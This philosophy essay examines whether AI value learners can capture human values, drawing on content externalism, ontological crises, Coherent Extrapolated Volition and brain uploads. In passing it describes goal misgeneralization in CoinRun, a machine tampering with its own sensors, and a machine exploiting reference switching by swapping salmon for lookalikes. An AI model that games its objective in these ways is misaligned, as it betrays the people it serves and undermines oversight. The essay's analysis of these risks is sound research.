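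Mara's behaviour won't resolve this either, because people act on their estimates, as she does when she keeps counting fish after the secret restocking. Her choices also can't show how much she cares about people whose lives she will never affect.

Wentworth asks what a variable in someone's head corresponds to. Content externalists have worked on the same problem, and Putnam answers in terms of natural kinds, Burge in terms of other speakers, and Millikan in terms of biological functions. But Wentworth also says that people's values may make no sense outside their own models of the world. A content externalist would find this too strong for Mara's concern for salmon, which is already about a lineage of real fish, even if her ideas about them are partly wrong.

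One suggestion is that the machine should rely on whatever the person would accept as a better way of tracking what she cares about. Mara would trust a geneticist over her own eyes about whether a fish was a salmon. She could come to trust a machine the same way, without sharing its model of biology. This works when someone defers to experts, but it works less well when a concept matches nothing in the world, because it is unclear what an expert would be tracking.

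### A mouse, some cheese and a thousand networks

Wentworth's problem would arise even if we could find all the relevant variables in someone's head. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goals are always in the head. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. In their view, its goal is cheese, and the environment partly defines that goal, so examining the mouse's brain would not reveal all of it.

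The example is less clear than Twin Earth. One could say instead that the mouse wants something yellow, and that the yellow things in its maze happen to be cheese. To decide between these descriptions, we need a theory of what determines a goal. Dretske would probably say that the mouse wants cheese if eating cheese is what strengthened its habit of approaching yellow things. Someone who cared more about prediction would ask what the mouse would do if we put a yellow block in the maze.

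Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks that used different sets of data. They then trained probes to identify each network's task from its weights (the strengths of its connections). Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes may have been unsuitable, but they think the deeper reason is that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

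That explanation doesn't support content externalism. To support it, the experiment would have needed networks with identical weights but different goals, like Mara and her twin. These networks had different weights, and a network's weights determine how it sorts any input. Running one of them on examples from both tasks would usually show which task it had learned. So the information was probably in the weights, in a form the probes could not use.

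The experiment still gives reason for caution about brain scans. The Othello probe worked on a single network, after researchers had matched that network's activity with many known positions. A probe for human values would have to work on people whose brains had developed differently. If caring about salmon takes a different form in each brain, a program trained on other people's scans might fail on Mara's even though her scans contained all the information it needed. Such differences would also be a problem for Lewis, who wants to interpret Karl's states by what the same states do in other people. He recognised that people might differ too much for this to help.

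### When the learner shares our world

A machine will rarely have someone's scan without knowing which planet she lives on. Most value learners will be on Earth, where nobody has found a second lineage of salmon, so *q* in the salmon formula will be almost exactly 1 and learning Mara's location will be worth almost nothing. If there is real doubt, perhaps because a hatchery has released similar fish, the machine could test a few of the fish.

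Davidson thought sharing a world was essential to understanding anyone. When Mara thinks "there's a salmon", the causes of her thought include the fish, the light it reflects and signals in her optic nerve. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig explains that Davidson used a second person to settle which cause the thought is about. If Mara and a friend both respond to the fish and to each other's responses, the fish is the cause they share, unlike the signals in their optic nerves. A machine with a camera on the riverbank could perhaps take the friend's place.

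A machine that shares Mara's language may need to learn even less. If its word "salmon" refers to the same fish as hers, the machine can correctly report that she wants the salmon to survive without knowing anything about the salmon's ancestry. Mara knows what she wants in much the same way, since she doesn't need to know their ancestry either.

This would work for a language model if its words refer to the same things as ours. Chalmers thinks such models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) traces one version of this view to Kripke's idea that a name like "Gödel" reaches us through a chain of speakers. A model learns the name from text that people wrote, so it may belong to the same chain. Mandelkern and Linzen hold this view, as do Cappelen and Dever.

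Other researchers think that training on text teaches a model only how words relate to one another, or that a model's words refer to things only after people have given it feedback. Søgaard objects to the second view because a model might already be so good that feedback changes nothing in it. Two identical models could then differ in whether their words refer to anything, only because one had received feedback and the other had not. He thinks this is absurd, but content externalists who emphasise history already accept such a difference in the case of Swampman, so the objection is unlikely to trouble them. Søgaard himself thinks reference in language models has both internal and external sources. For example, the pattern of relations among colour words might be enough to fix what "red" refers to, while what a person's name refers to depends more on the chain of speakers.

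Suppose the inheritance view is right, and engineers on the two planets train identical models on identical text. Each model's word "salmon" would refer to the local fish, just as each woman's does. Each model could correctly report what its local woman wanted. But if the vaccine labels gave only genetic codes, a correct report would not be enough to choose the right vaccine. The model would also need the genetic code of the fish that people around it call "salmon", which a model on Earth could look up.

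Inherited reference helps less when people use a word in different ways. When Ines asks for a democracy, a model trained on text from many countries may not have learned the word quite as her neighbours use it. She also may not want whatever they mean by it, since she might say that elections were all she ever wanted. And training on public text won't show which person she means by "my sister".

The machine could ask Ines whether she would still be satisfied if she learned that people around her used "democracy" more strictly, or ask Mara whether she would mind if someone replaced the salmon with fish that looked the same. Their answers would depend on what was in their heads, and would show which facts about the world the machine needed to find out. The machine would have to assume that they understood the questions and answered honestly, an assumption close to another of Lewis's principles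 for interpreting Karl. Even then, it would learn only what they value now, and they may later come to care about things they haven't yet met.

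## Carrying values into new environments

One night, while Mara sleeps, someone moves her to her twin's planet and leaves her in a house just like her own, beside the twin's river. She never finds out. For the next twenty years she counts the fish there every autumn and campaigns to protect them. Her concern for salmon began on Earth, but every fish she has seen since the move belongs to the other lineage. Which fish does she want to survive?

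### What happens to the word "salmon"

Burge discussed moves like this in 1988. On the first morning, Mara's word "salmon" still refers to the Earth lineage, just as the astronaut on Twin Earth still means H2O by "water". But she will use the word around the local fish and talk about them with her new neighbours. Content externalists think her word will therefore slowly come to refer to those fish instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains. This change is called reference switching, and Mara would not notice it. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of lecture notes, quotes Burge's remark that such a person "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

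The philosopher Jane Heal has tried to explain how the change happens. On Putnam's theory, a fish counts as a salmon if it is the same kind as certain samples that speakers remember and can recognise. After long enough on the new planet, Mara's samples will be local. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Heal points out that people who had just moved would give a mixed list if asked what they meant. Mara might mention both the fish that leapt at the weir when she was a girl and the ones she counted this morning, so it is hard to say when the switch would be complete.

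It is also hard to say which concept or concepts Mara would end up with. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Paul Boghossian describes two possibilities. The new concept might replace the old one, so that she could no longer think about Earth's salmon, or she might have both concepts and use one word for them. Other philosophers suggest a single concept that covers both kinds. What she values depends on which of these is right. If the new concept replaces the old one, Mara has stopped wanting Earth's salmon to survive, although nothing changed her mind. If she has two concepts, she may want both lineages to survive. If she has one broad concept, she gets what she wants as long as either lineage survives.

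Suppose Mara says, "I have looked after salmon since I was a girl, and I still do," and we assume that she means the same kind of fish throughout. If we take the second half to be about the local fish, the first half expresses a false memory. If we instead take the first half to be about Earth's salmon, she is wrong about what she looks after now. Heal gives a similar pair of arguments about water and thinks that either interpretation may be better, depending on our purposes.

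Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, suggests that we should normally interpret people by their current surroundings. He makes an exception for people who have just arrived, and perhaps for people reporting a particular event from before the move. In doubtful cases, he asks whether they would reject the local interpretation if they learned what had happened. This test seems especially suitable for values. If Mara learned the truth and first asked who had been looking after the salmon at home, her old value would still seem to be about those salmon. She might well refuse to abandon the local fish too, because she would have come to care about them after twenty years.

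### Would she know that her values had changed?

If a move can change what Mara wants without her noticing, we may wonder whether she ever knew what she wanted. Boghossian uses this worry to challenge content externalism. His memory argument concerns thoughts in general, but we can restate it for Mara's desire:

1. If Mara has forgotten nothing, she still knows everything she knew before the move.
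2. She has forgotten nothing.
3. She does not know now that she used to want salmon, meaning fish of the Earth lineage, to survive.
4. So she did not know it before the move either.

Boghossian calls the problem a paradox because he cannot accept the conclusion that people are ignorant of their own minds, but cannot see how to avoid it. He thinks that narrow content also faces a version of the problem. On most theories of narrow content, what a thought is about depends on what it tends to cause, and nobody can observe that just by looking inward.

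Critics have rejected each of the premises. People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows that there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she enters a district full of fake barn fronts, even if she still correctly believes it. An unnoticed move to another planet might undermine Mara's knowledge in the same way. Burge rejects step 3 because he thinks memory preserves a thought's original content. Peter Ludlow once argued that the content of a memory depends instead on where the person recalls it, though he later gave up this view. He thought such memories would be more useful, because someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water needs to remember, on Twin Earth, that people can drown in the local liquid. More recently, Richardson complains in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* that both sides ignore what scientists have learned about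 memory.

Ludlow's defence works less well for values. A warning about drowning serves its purpose if it keeps Mara out of the local river. But if she promised her dying father to look after the salmon, she does not keep the promise by looking after other fish. She might reason, "I promised to protect the salmon, and these are salmon, so I promised to protect these." If "salmon" refers to different fish in the two premises, her reasoning fails and she has no way to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a common reply, that the word refers to the local kind both times. Her reasoning is then valid, but she misremembers which fish she promised to protect.

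Burge's account of self-knowledge is also of limited help. He observes that anyone who judges "I am thinking that writing requires concentration" is thereby thinking it, so the judgement must be true wherever she lives. Boghossian replies that this doesn't work for standing desires, because judging "I want the salmon to survive" does not make Mara want it. After a move, her present thought could also be about the local fish while her old desire was still about Earth's.

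Ordinary moves between countries can have the same effect. "Chicory" and "endive" swap meanings between American and British English, and people without training can't tell the two salad leaves apart. An American who settled in London could slowly come to use "endive" for what Americans call "chicory". Ludlow thinks unnoticed switches between groups of speakers are common. If Ines moved to a country where people used "democracy" more loosely, and she deferred to them as she had to her old neighbours, what would satisfy her desire for democracy could change without her noticing. Psychologists' questionnaires for migrants would not detect this either.

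### Which environment governs

The theories of content from earlier in the debate give different answers about which fish Mara wants to survive.

| What determines content | The morning after the move | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| The present environment | Perhaps the local fish already | The local fish |
| The environment she has lived in for long enough (reference switching) | Earth's salmon | The local fish, or both kinds |
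| The history that formed the value | Earth's salmon | Earth's salmon, though she may have formed a second value about the local fish |
| What is inside her (narrow content) | The same function as before, which picks out Earth's salmon | The same function, but what it picks out depends on how she would respond to the whole story |

Chalmers's function takes a person's whole position as its input, including their past. We could describe to Mara someone who lived beside one lineage of fish for forty years and then, without knowing it, beside another for twenty. We could then ask her which fish were salmon, supposing that this life was her own. Some people would answer "the first kind" and others "both". If Chalmers is right, Mara's brain already determines what she would say, so it is partly up to her which environment determines what she means by "salmon". Content externalists who use Goldberg's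 test reach nearly the same result in a different way.

Applying reference switching to values without any such test has an odd consequence even if Mara never moves. After the secret restocking of her own river, she would also spend years watching the new fish and talking about them. Her word "salmon" would slowly come to refer to them, and she would eventually have what she wanted again, although nobody had brought the old fish back. A machine tasked with satisfying her desires could exploit this by replacing the salmon with a hardier lookalike and waiting. It seems better to say that her words may come to refer to the new fish while her old value still concerns the old ones, unless she would accept the change if she knew about it.

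### When a concept fits nothing, or two things

A new environment may contain nothing that fits a person's concept. Philosophers have imagined a Dry Earth where the lakes and rivers hold only holograms of water, and nobody there has noticed. The inhabitants' word "water" refers to nothing, so a wish that the rivers never run dry isn't about any real liquid. People face similar questions about simulated worlds.

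Segal thinks empty concepts pose a problem for content externalism. If "unicorn" just means a horse with a horn, the concept has the same content in every environment, whether or not unicorns exist there. On this view, people who care about something that doesn't exist can rely only on their own description of it. Wentworth's discussion of the pointers problem includes a woman who wants her ancestors' ghosts to be happy. We could ask which parts of her description of the ghosts matter to her. If she mainly wants the family to remember and honour the dead, her relatives can do that even if there are no ghosts. But if she wants the dead themselves to feel happy, nothing will satisfy that wish, and anyone who substituted a memorial would be deciding for her.

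A concept or goal can also fit two things that always occur together until the environment changes. Langosco and colleagues showed this for machines in 2022, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

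Everything the program did in training fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. As with the mouse that learned to look for something yellow, which goal it had depends on whether we identify a goal by the history that produced it or by what the system does in new situations. We can at least learn more about the program by moving the coin. Moving Mara to another planet wouldn't give us similar evidence, because she would behave the same way whichever lineage she cared about, unless someone explained to her what had happened.

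### When the map of the world changes

People can also become disoriented without entering a new environment, by learning that the world is not as they thought. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studies this problem for machines. He considers an agent with a model of the world, which he calls an ontology, and a utility function that scores each state in the model. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks the old states, it can no longer use its utility function to decide what to do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a machine might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so a machine that learned quantum physics would need a new definition.

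We could avoid the problem by scoring only the agent's sensor readings, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build machines want them to change the world, and a machine scored only on those readings might tamper with its sensors.

He proposes to translate new states into old ones. Let *O*₀ be the old model, *O*₁ the new one and *U* the utility function on the old model. If φ is a map from new states to old states, we can score a new state *s* by translating it first:

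*U*₁(*s*) = *U*(φ(*s*))

The map may be uncertain, in which case the new score is an average over the old states that *s* might correspond to. To find a good map, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new. The agent could then predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with φ, predicting the result there, and translating that back with ψ. A good pair of maps makes this prediction match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible, and does the same in the other direction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and has a program adjust the maps step by step to reduce the total.

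De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five places. De Blanc ran his program ten times from random starting points, and the best result was the map below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

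| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same, since the agent should still stand at the right end. The other goal becomes slightly less precise, because the middle place half fits a concept that used to fit exactly one place. De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

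He also requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models and to match identical structures exactly. Before anyone had studied the fishes' ancestry, a model of Mara's river and a model of her twin's would have had the same structure, because both kinds of fish arrive in autumn, leap and spawn. The method would therefore map Earth's salmon onto the fish in her twin's river. That would suit a neighbour who only enjoys seeing big fish leap, but it would be a mistake for someone who cares about the lineage. The method could avoid this mistake only if the old model already included ancestry.

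In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that people, like robots, face ontological crises. He imagines a household robot that collects spare change. Its goals refer to everyday objects such as coins, so it crashes when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics. Dai thinks human values also depend on a simple model, which divides the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter". For instance, people care how much pain someone is in, as if pain were a label attached to the person, but physics describes only particles and their movements.

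Most people who learn physics go on living as before. Dai thinks this is because they keep the old model for their values and use physics only when they need a prediction. He doubts that this will still work if there are many copies of one person, or group minds with no clear boundaries between individuals. He also thinks there may be no principled way to translate human values into a new model, because evolution put our everyday model together haphazardly.

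The LessWrong wiki's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, since a world without God still contains oneself, other people and matter. He seems right about how much of the model changes, but perhaps not about how much the change matters. Someone who had organised her life around pleasing God could lose nearly everything she was aiming at. One reader commented on Dai's post that it is harder to discover that something isn't real than to discover that it isn't fundamental. Salmon still exist after we learn that they consist of particles, unlike ghosts, which don't exist at all.

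Another reader objected that our values already concern the real world, because the world produces our everyday model in a definite way. If *m* is the process that leads from the world to Mara's picture of it, and *u* scores the pictures, then *u*(*m*(world)) scores the world directly, and physics can describe *m* like any other process. This resembles content externalism, since it uses Mara's connection to her surroundings to say what her values are about. But *m* also includes her mistakes. After the restocking, it would still produce a picture with salmon in it, so the combined function would score the river as if nothing had happened. We would need to correct *m* first, which requires knowing which of its outputs Mara would count as errors.

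### Ants and their advisers

Translation may be impossible if the new world is too far beyond a person's concepts. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this with invented memoirs by humans who serve ants. These humans stand for a superintelligent AI that serves us. Conitzer assumes that they sincerely do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it, and asks whether this would turn out well for the ants.

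In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When a disease destroys the colonies, they don't know what to do, because no ant could have asked them to study medicine. In the second, they have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to kill more of them. In other memoirs, they may study a fungus that is killing the ants but not act on what they learn, or they may only tell the ants about it, which is useless because ants can't understand infection. If they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, they can steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. The humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, and never find out whether the ants would have liked to live somewhere else.

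The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. Its members try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decide, after some controversy, that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. He thinks that if the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying mostly on its own view of what is good for ants.

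The analogy may exaggerate the problem for people. Unlike an ant, which can't learn about fungi, Mara can learn about genetics and the other planet and could then tell us what she thinks. Conitzer considers whether people could eventually understand everything important with enough help, but finds no good reason to be confident that they could. He also thinks the prospects depend partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover them without our guidance, but we might not like the result. He asks whether we would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

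### What Fred would want

The Council's task is a form of extrapolation. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for how an AI might do this for humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition.

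Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should start by acting on humankind's extrapolated volition, so far as people's extrapolated wishes agree. Some clauses of his definition require facts that are not in anyone's brain.

| We should ask what people would want if they… | What this means | Facts needed besides brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was | Where the diamond is |
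| "thought faster" | A week's more thought might reveal a simpler way to reach a banana | Few, if people only reason from what they already know |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, but wishes he were free of hatred | Few, unless becoming better depends on new experiences |
| "had grown up farther together" | People change through contact with one another, so nobody should grow up "in a padded cell" | Whom people would meet and how they would interact |

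Under further clauses, the AI should rely on the parts of the extrapolation that converge and on wishes that support one another. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. The AI should also extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they would want, and it may revise its method accordingly.

If content externalism is right, the AI would need facts about the environment even before the first clause. If Fred's people use "diamond" for some other clear stone, the AI must know this to work out what he hopes to find. Content internalists can say that Fred's brain already determines what he wants, in the narrow sense, and that the AI needs to know his position only to apply it. On a historical view, the AI must also know Fred's past, because a duplicate with a different past might want something else, or nothing. If notebooks and institutions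 can be parts of people's values, the AI has to include them in its starting point. And if people form new values through what they encounter, the AI needs the most important environmental facts for the clause about growing up together, because someone or something has to supply the encounters.

### Two months in a different order

The order of those encounters could affect the result. Suppose Mara will spend one month in the town downstream, which floods every spring and wants a dam, and one month with biologists at the river. Let *w* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that she gives to the salmon when their interests conflict with the town's. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5, a month in the town moves it halfway towards 0, and a month with the biologists moves it halfway towards 1.

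Town first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

Biologists first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

Mara has the same two experiences in both cases but ends up favouring the salmon in one and the town in the other. Real people are more complicated, and we don't know how often order matters this much. Order would not matter if the two months only gave her evidence about a fixed question and she weighed all of it properly at the end. So if order makes a lasting difference, either she is reasoning badly or the experiences are changing what she cares about, not just informing her.

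If we asked Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, how to design a good one, he would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky thinks different possible future Freds would probably design different AIs, and he calls this unpredictability "spread". He calls self-contradiction "muddle", as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain a future self's choice to the person as he is now. Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide.

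### Finding out or choosing

In the case of Fred and the boxes, extrapolation seems to discover what he already wanted. He wanted the diamond all along, and would agree at once if someone showed him where it was. Extrapolation can also discover what he already wants regarding things he has never heard of. Yudkowsky says that Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. His present wishes already rule that out. For someone like Ines, who wants fairness itself, extrapolation could also discover what is fair, if moral realists are right.

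The argument that extrapolating values involves choosing them is stronger for Mara's two months, because whoever decides the order partly decides what she ends up valuing. Extrapolating her wishes "as she would want" doesn't remove the difficulty, because the AI needs a method for finding out how she would want it done, and different methods might give different answers. One of Dai's readers made a similar point about translating values into a new model of the world, suggesting that the problem may be too many acceptable translations rather than none.

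An AI could run the extrapolation in many different orders and accept only the results they share. This would remove much of the arbitrariness, but agreement wouldn't show that Mara had valued the result all along. Nearly everyone who takes a sufficiently addictive drug comes to crave it, whatever order other things happen to them in, and we wouldn't say they wanted it beforehand. The result should also be something Mara would accept now if someone explained it to her. Fred would object if someone replaced him with a potted plant and called the waving of its leaves his extrapolated volition, to use Yudkowsky's joking example.

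Yudkowsky suggests treating warnings differently from requests when results are too distant to explain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, if many of the people Mara might become would bitterly regret losing the salmon, an AI should be slow to approve a dam that would wipe out the fish, even if it couldn't yet tell which of those people she would be.

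## Whether an uploaded person keeps their values

An upload is a running computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Suppose Mara, in old age, lets engineers scan her brain in fine detail and start an emulation of it when she dies. The emulation wakes up, remembers the river and says, "I want the salmon to survive."

People who think that values depend on the brain alone might expect the uploaded Mara to keep hers. But the brain-alone formula covers only people who match in *B*, and an upload has no brain cells. At most, it shares the organisation of Mara's brain, meaning the way her inner states depended on one another and on what reached her senses. If *O*(*B*) stands for that organisation, the upload is sure to keep her values only if a stronger claim is true:

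*V* = *g*(*O*(*B*))

Content externalists would object that even this leaves out *E*. So the upload might lack Mara's values because the emulation omits something that valuing requires, or because the upload's surroundings change what those values are about. We can start by assuming the emulation is perfect and changing only the surroundings.

### A camera on the riverbank

The engineers might connect the uploaded Mara to the ordinary world by giving her a camera and a microphone beside her old river, a phone line to her neighbours, and a robot she can use to count fish.

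In "Brains in a Vat" (1981), Putnam describes a computer that talks as well as a person but has no sense organs and no way to act. As Ludwig (1992) explains in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, the computer would go on talking about apples exactly as before if they ceased to exist, and Putnam concludes that it never referred to them. By contrast, if the salmon failed to return one autumn, the uploaded Mara would see that the river was empty and ask her neighbours what had happened.

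She is in contact with Earth's salmon, talks to people who use the word for them, and has the function that Mara had. Most theories of content therefore agree that her wish is about the Earth lineage, and that the same outcomes would satisfy it as would have satisfied Mara's.

A historical theorist could also say that the upload keeps Mara's concern for salmon, even though the upload has never stood beside a river. The engineers copied her from Mara, whose concern came from years of dealing with real salmon. In the same way, a photocopy of a letter is still about whatever the letter was about. Swampman, by contrast, is a duplicate that lightning made by chance, and on Davidson's view he has no values.

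### Twenty years beside a simulated river

Suppose instead that the engineers put the uploaded Mara in a detailed simulation of her valley and don't tell her. On the first morning she sees silver fish leaping at the weir and thinks the salmon are back. She is wrong, because her word still refers to the fish on Earth. Chalmers (2003) argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that a brain connected to a simulated world would have mostly true beliefs, but he adds the condition "at least if it has always been in the vat", which the newly uploaded Mara doesn't meet.

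If reference switching works as content externalists describe, her word will gradually come to refer to something in the simulation. This might not take long by our clocks, since a computer that ran her a thousand times faster than a brain would simulate twenty years of her life in just over a week.

It is less clear what the word "salmon" would then refer to. Putnam suggested three possibilities for "tree" as used by a brain that has always been in a vat, and Chalmers's view adds a fourth. We can apply all four to "salmon".

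| What "salmon" might come to refer to | What it would take for the salmon to survive |
|---|---|
| Fish in the image | Fish keep appearing to whoever looks |
| The electronic impulses that cause experiences of fish | The computer keeps sending those impulses |
| The features of the program that produce the impulses | The program keeps those features, perhaps even when nobody is looking |
| Simulated fish that really exist and consist of bits | The simulated fish go on hatching and spawning |

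These differ if the simulation saves computing power by simulating the fish only when someone looks at the river. Fish would still appear every autumn, but nothing would be swimming there between visits. Mara wanted the salmon to survive even if nobody ever visited the river, so this would hardly satisfy a value like hers. Satisfying it would probably take a simulation like one that Chalmers imagines, which tracks every particle.

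Whoever runs the computer could let the last of Earth's salmon die and tell her, truthfully in the language she now speaks, that the salmon were thriving. But as with the secret restocking, her old value would probably still be about the original fish.

The engineers could avoid most of this by telling her where she was. She would then have separate names for the two kinds of fish and could say what she wanted for each.

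### Growing up in the simulation

Petra, unlike Mara, has lived her whole life in the simulation. She began as a simulated infant and grew up beside the simulated river, and she also wants the salmon to survive.

Chalmers's argument applies most directly to someone like her. He considers three claims about our own world. Physical processes might consist of computations at a level below particles. Beings outside our space and time might have created the physical world. And our minds might be outside physical space while still interacting with it, much as Descartes believed. We can't rule out any of these claims, and none of them implies that there are no tables or hands. Quantum mechanics likewise changed what people thought chairs were made of without showing that there were no chairs. Chalmers argues that living in a simulation amounts to all three claims being true, with the creators having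 designed the computations to simulate a world. So people who have always lived in a simulation have real hands, which consist of bits.

On this view, Petra's salmon are real, and her wish comes true if they survive, even if every salmon on Earth dies. Chalmers later defended the view in his book *Reality+*, where he also argues that people can live a good life in a simulation. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he replies to commentaries by Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who deny that the objects in a simulation are real. If they are right, Petra may be like the woman who wants her ancestors' ghosts to be happy, because nothing exists that could satisfy her wish.

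A simulation of Mara's valley would have designers, which complicates the case. Putnam excluded designers from his story. *Brains in a Vat*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that his brains have always been in their vat and that the arrangement came about at random. Petra speaks English, which the engineers brought in from outside, so her word "salmon" reached her through a chain of speakers that leads back to Earth's fish. But she has used it all her life for the fish in front of her. If she learned the truth, she might accept that people first used the word for other fish and still say that she cares about these. Her value would then be about simulated fish, whatever her word refers to.

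### Wishes that reach outside

In Chalmers's view, words that aren't Twin-Earthable, such as "friend", mean the same inside a simulation as outside it. So if the other people in the simulation are conscious, Petra really has friends.

Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, thinks this causes a problem. In his view, words like "water" name kinds of structure, while words like "friend" name kinds of role. Unlike a proper name, which refers to one individual, a word for a kind covers everything of that kind, including things no speaker has come across. "City" and "desert" seem to name roles. So if the computer running a simulation is in Tucson, someone in the simulation who believes she isn't in a desert city may be wrong.

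Hanley writes about knowledge, but the same point applies to desires. Suppose Petra wants no river anywhere to run dry. If anything that plays the part of a river is a river, then her wish covers rivers on Earth too. A drought there could leave it unsatisfied, even though she has never heard of Earth.

Hanley considers the reply that every such word also requires the right sort of material, so that Petra's word "river" means a river made of bits. He finds that this works only if the world outside isn't a simulation too. If Earth also consisted of bits, her word would apply to its rivers as well. Petra can't find out whether it does, so she can't know exactly what she wants for rivers.

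This is less of a problem for values than for knowledge. People often want things without knowing their full extent, and someone who wants no creature to suffer would probably be glad if her wish covered creatures she had never heard of. It also means that the values to which the Twin Earth argument doesn't apply, such as the wish for friends or for pain to stop, are the ones an upload could most easily carry into a simulation without changing what they are about.

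### The original world or the familiar one

Even if we knew which fish a person's value was about, the person might not go on caring about those fish after learning that he or she lived in a simulation. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about the experience machine, which Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give you wonderful experiences for the rest of your life, and you would believe they were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect to it, and that this shows they care about more than how their lives feel. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's own version chose reality.

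They may have been choosing the life they already had. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010. He told students to imagine that they had been living in a simulation and could now leave it, and he gave each version of this story to 24 students. In one version, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and only three students wanted to leave the simulation. This shows little, because prison is unpleasant whether or not it is real. Another version said only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% preferred to stay.

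The philosopher Basil Smith criticised the small groups and pointed out that leaving also meant losing everyone the participants knew. He tested a similar story on a more varied sample from two countries, with more emphasis on having to start again in reality, and 71% chose to stay. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes such answers partly to status quo bias (an undue preference for keeping things as they are) and partly to dislike of risk.

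Weijers tried to remove that bias. He asked people to decide on behalf of a stranger, cut details that might distract them, and made sure neither option was the only life the stranger knew. Together, these changes raised the share of people choosing the machine by 40 percentage points compared with Nozick's version. He concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences affect how well a life goes.

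Relationships may matter more than either reality or habit. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that 42% of 140 Americans recruited online thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. A second group of 101 read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines. They would never meet these people again in either world, although the machine would supply convincing imitations. In that group, 68% thought they should accept. Many people therefore seem to value the real world largely because of the people in it.

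These results suggest that Petra would probably want to stay where she was. They are weaker evidence about the uploaded Mara, who remembers one river and has grown used to another, whereas the people in De Brigard's story had known only the simulation. Participants in the 2018 survey also judged what would be best for themselves, setting aside effects on anyone else. Someone could move into a simulation for her own comfort and still want the salmon on Earth to survive, just as people who emigrate go on caring about their parents.

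### What a wiring diagram leaves out

So far the emulation has been perfect. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a more realistic one would want anything.

He first considers whether an upload would need a body, or the tools that the extended mind thesis counts as parts of a mind. He doesn't think either need would be a serious obstacle. Engineers who could copy an entire brain could also supply simulated senses, limbs and objects, so these needs would limit only the surroundings in which an upload could run. For Mara, the engineers might have to include a heart that can race when she is afraid for the fish, and a copy of her notebook if she had come to depend on it.

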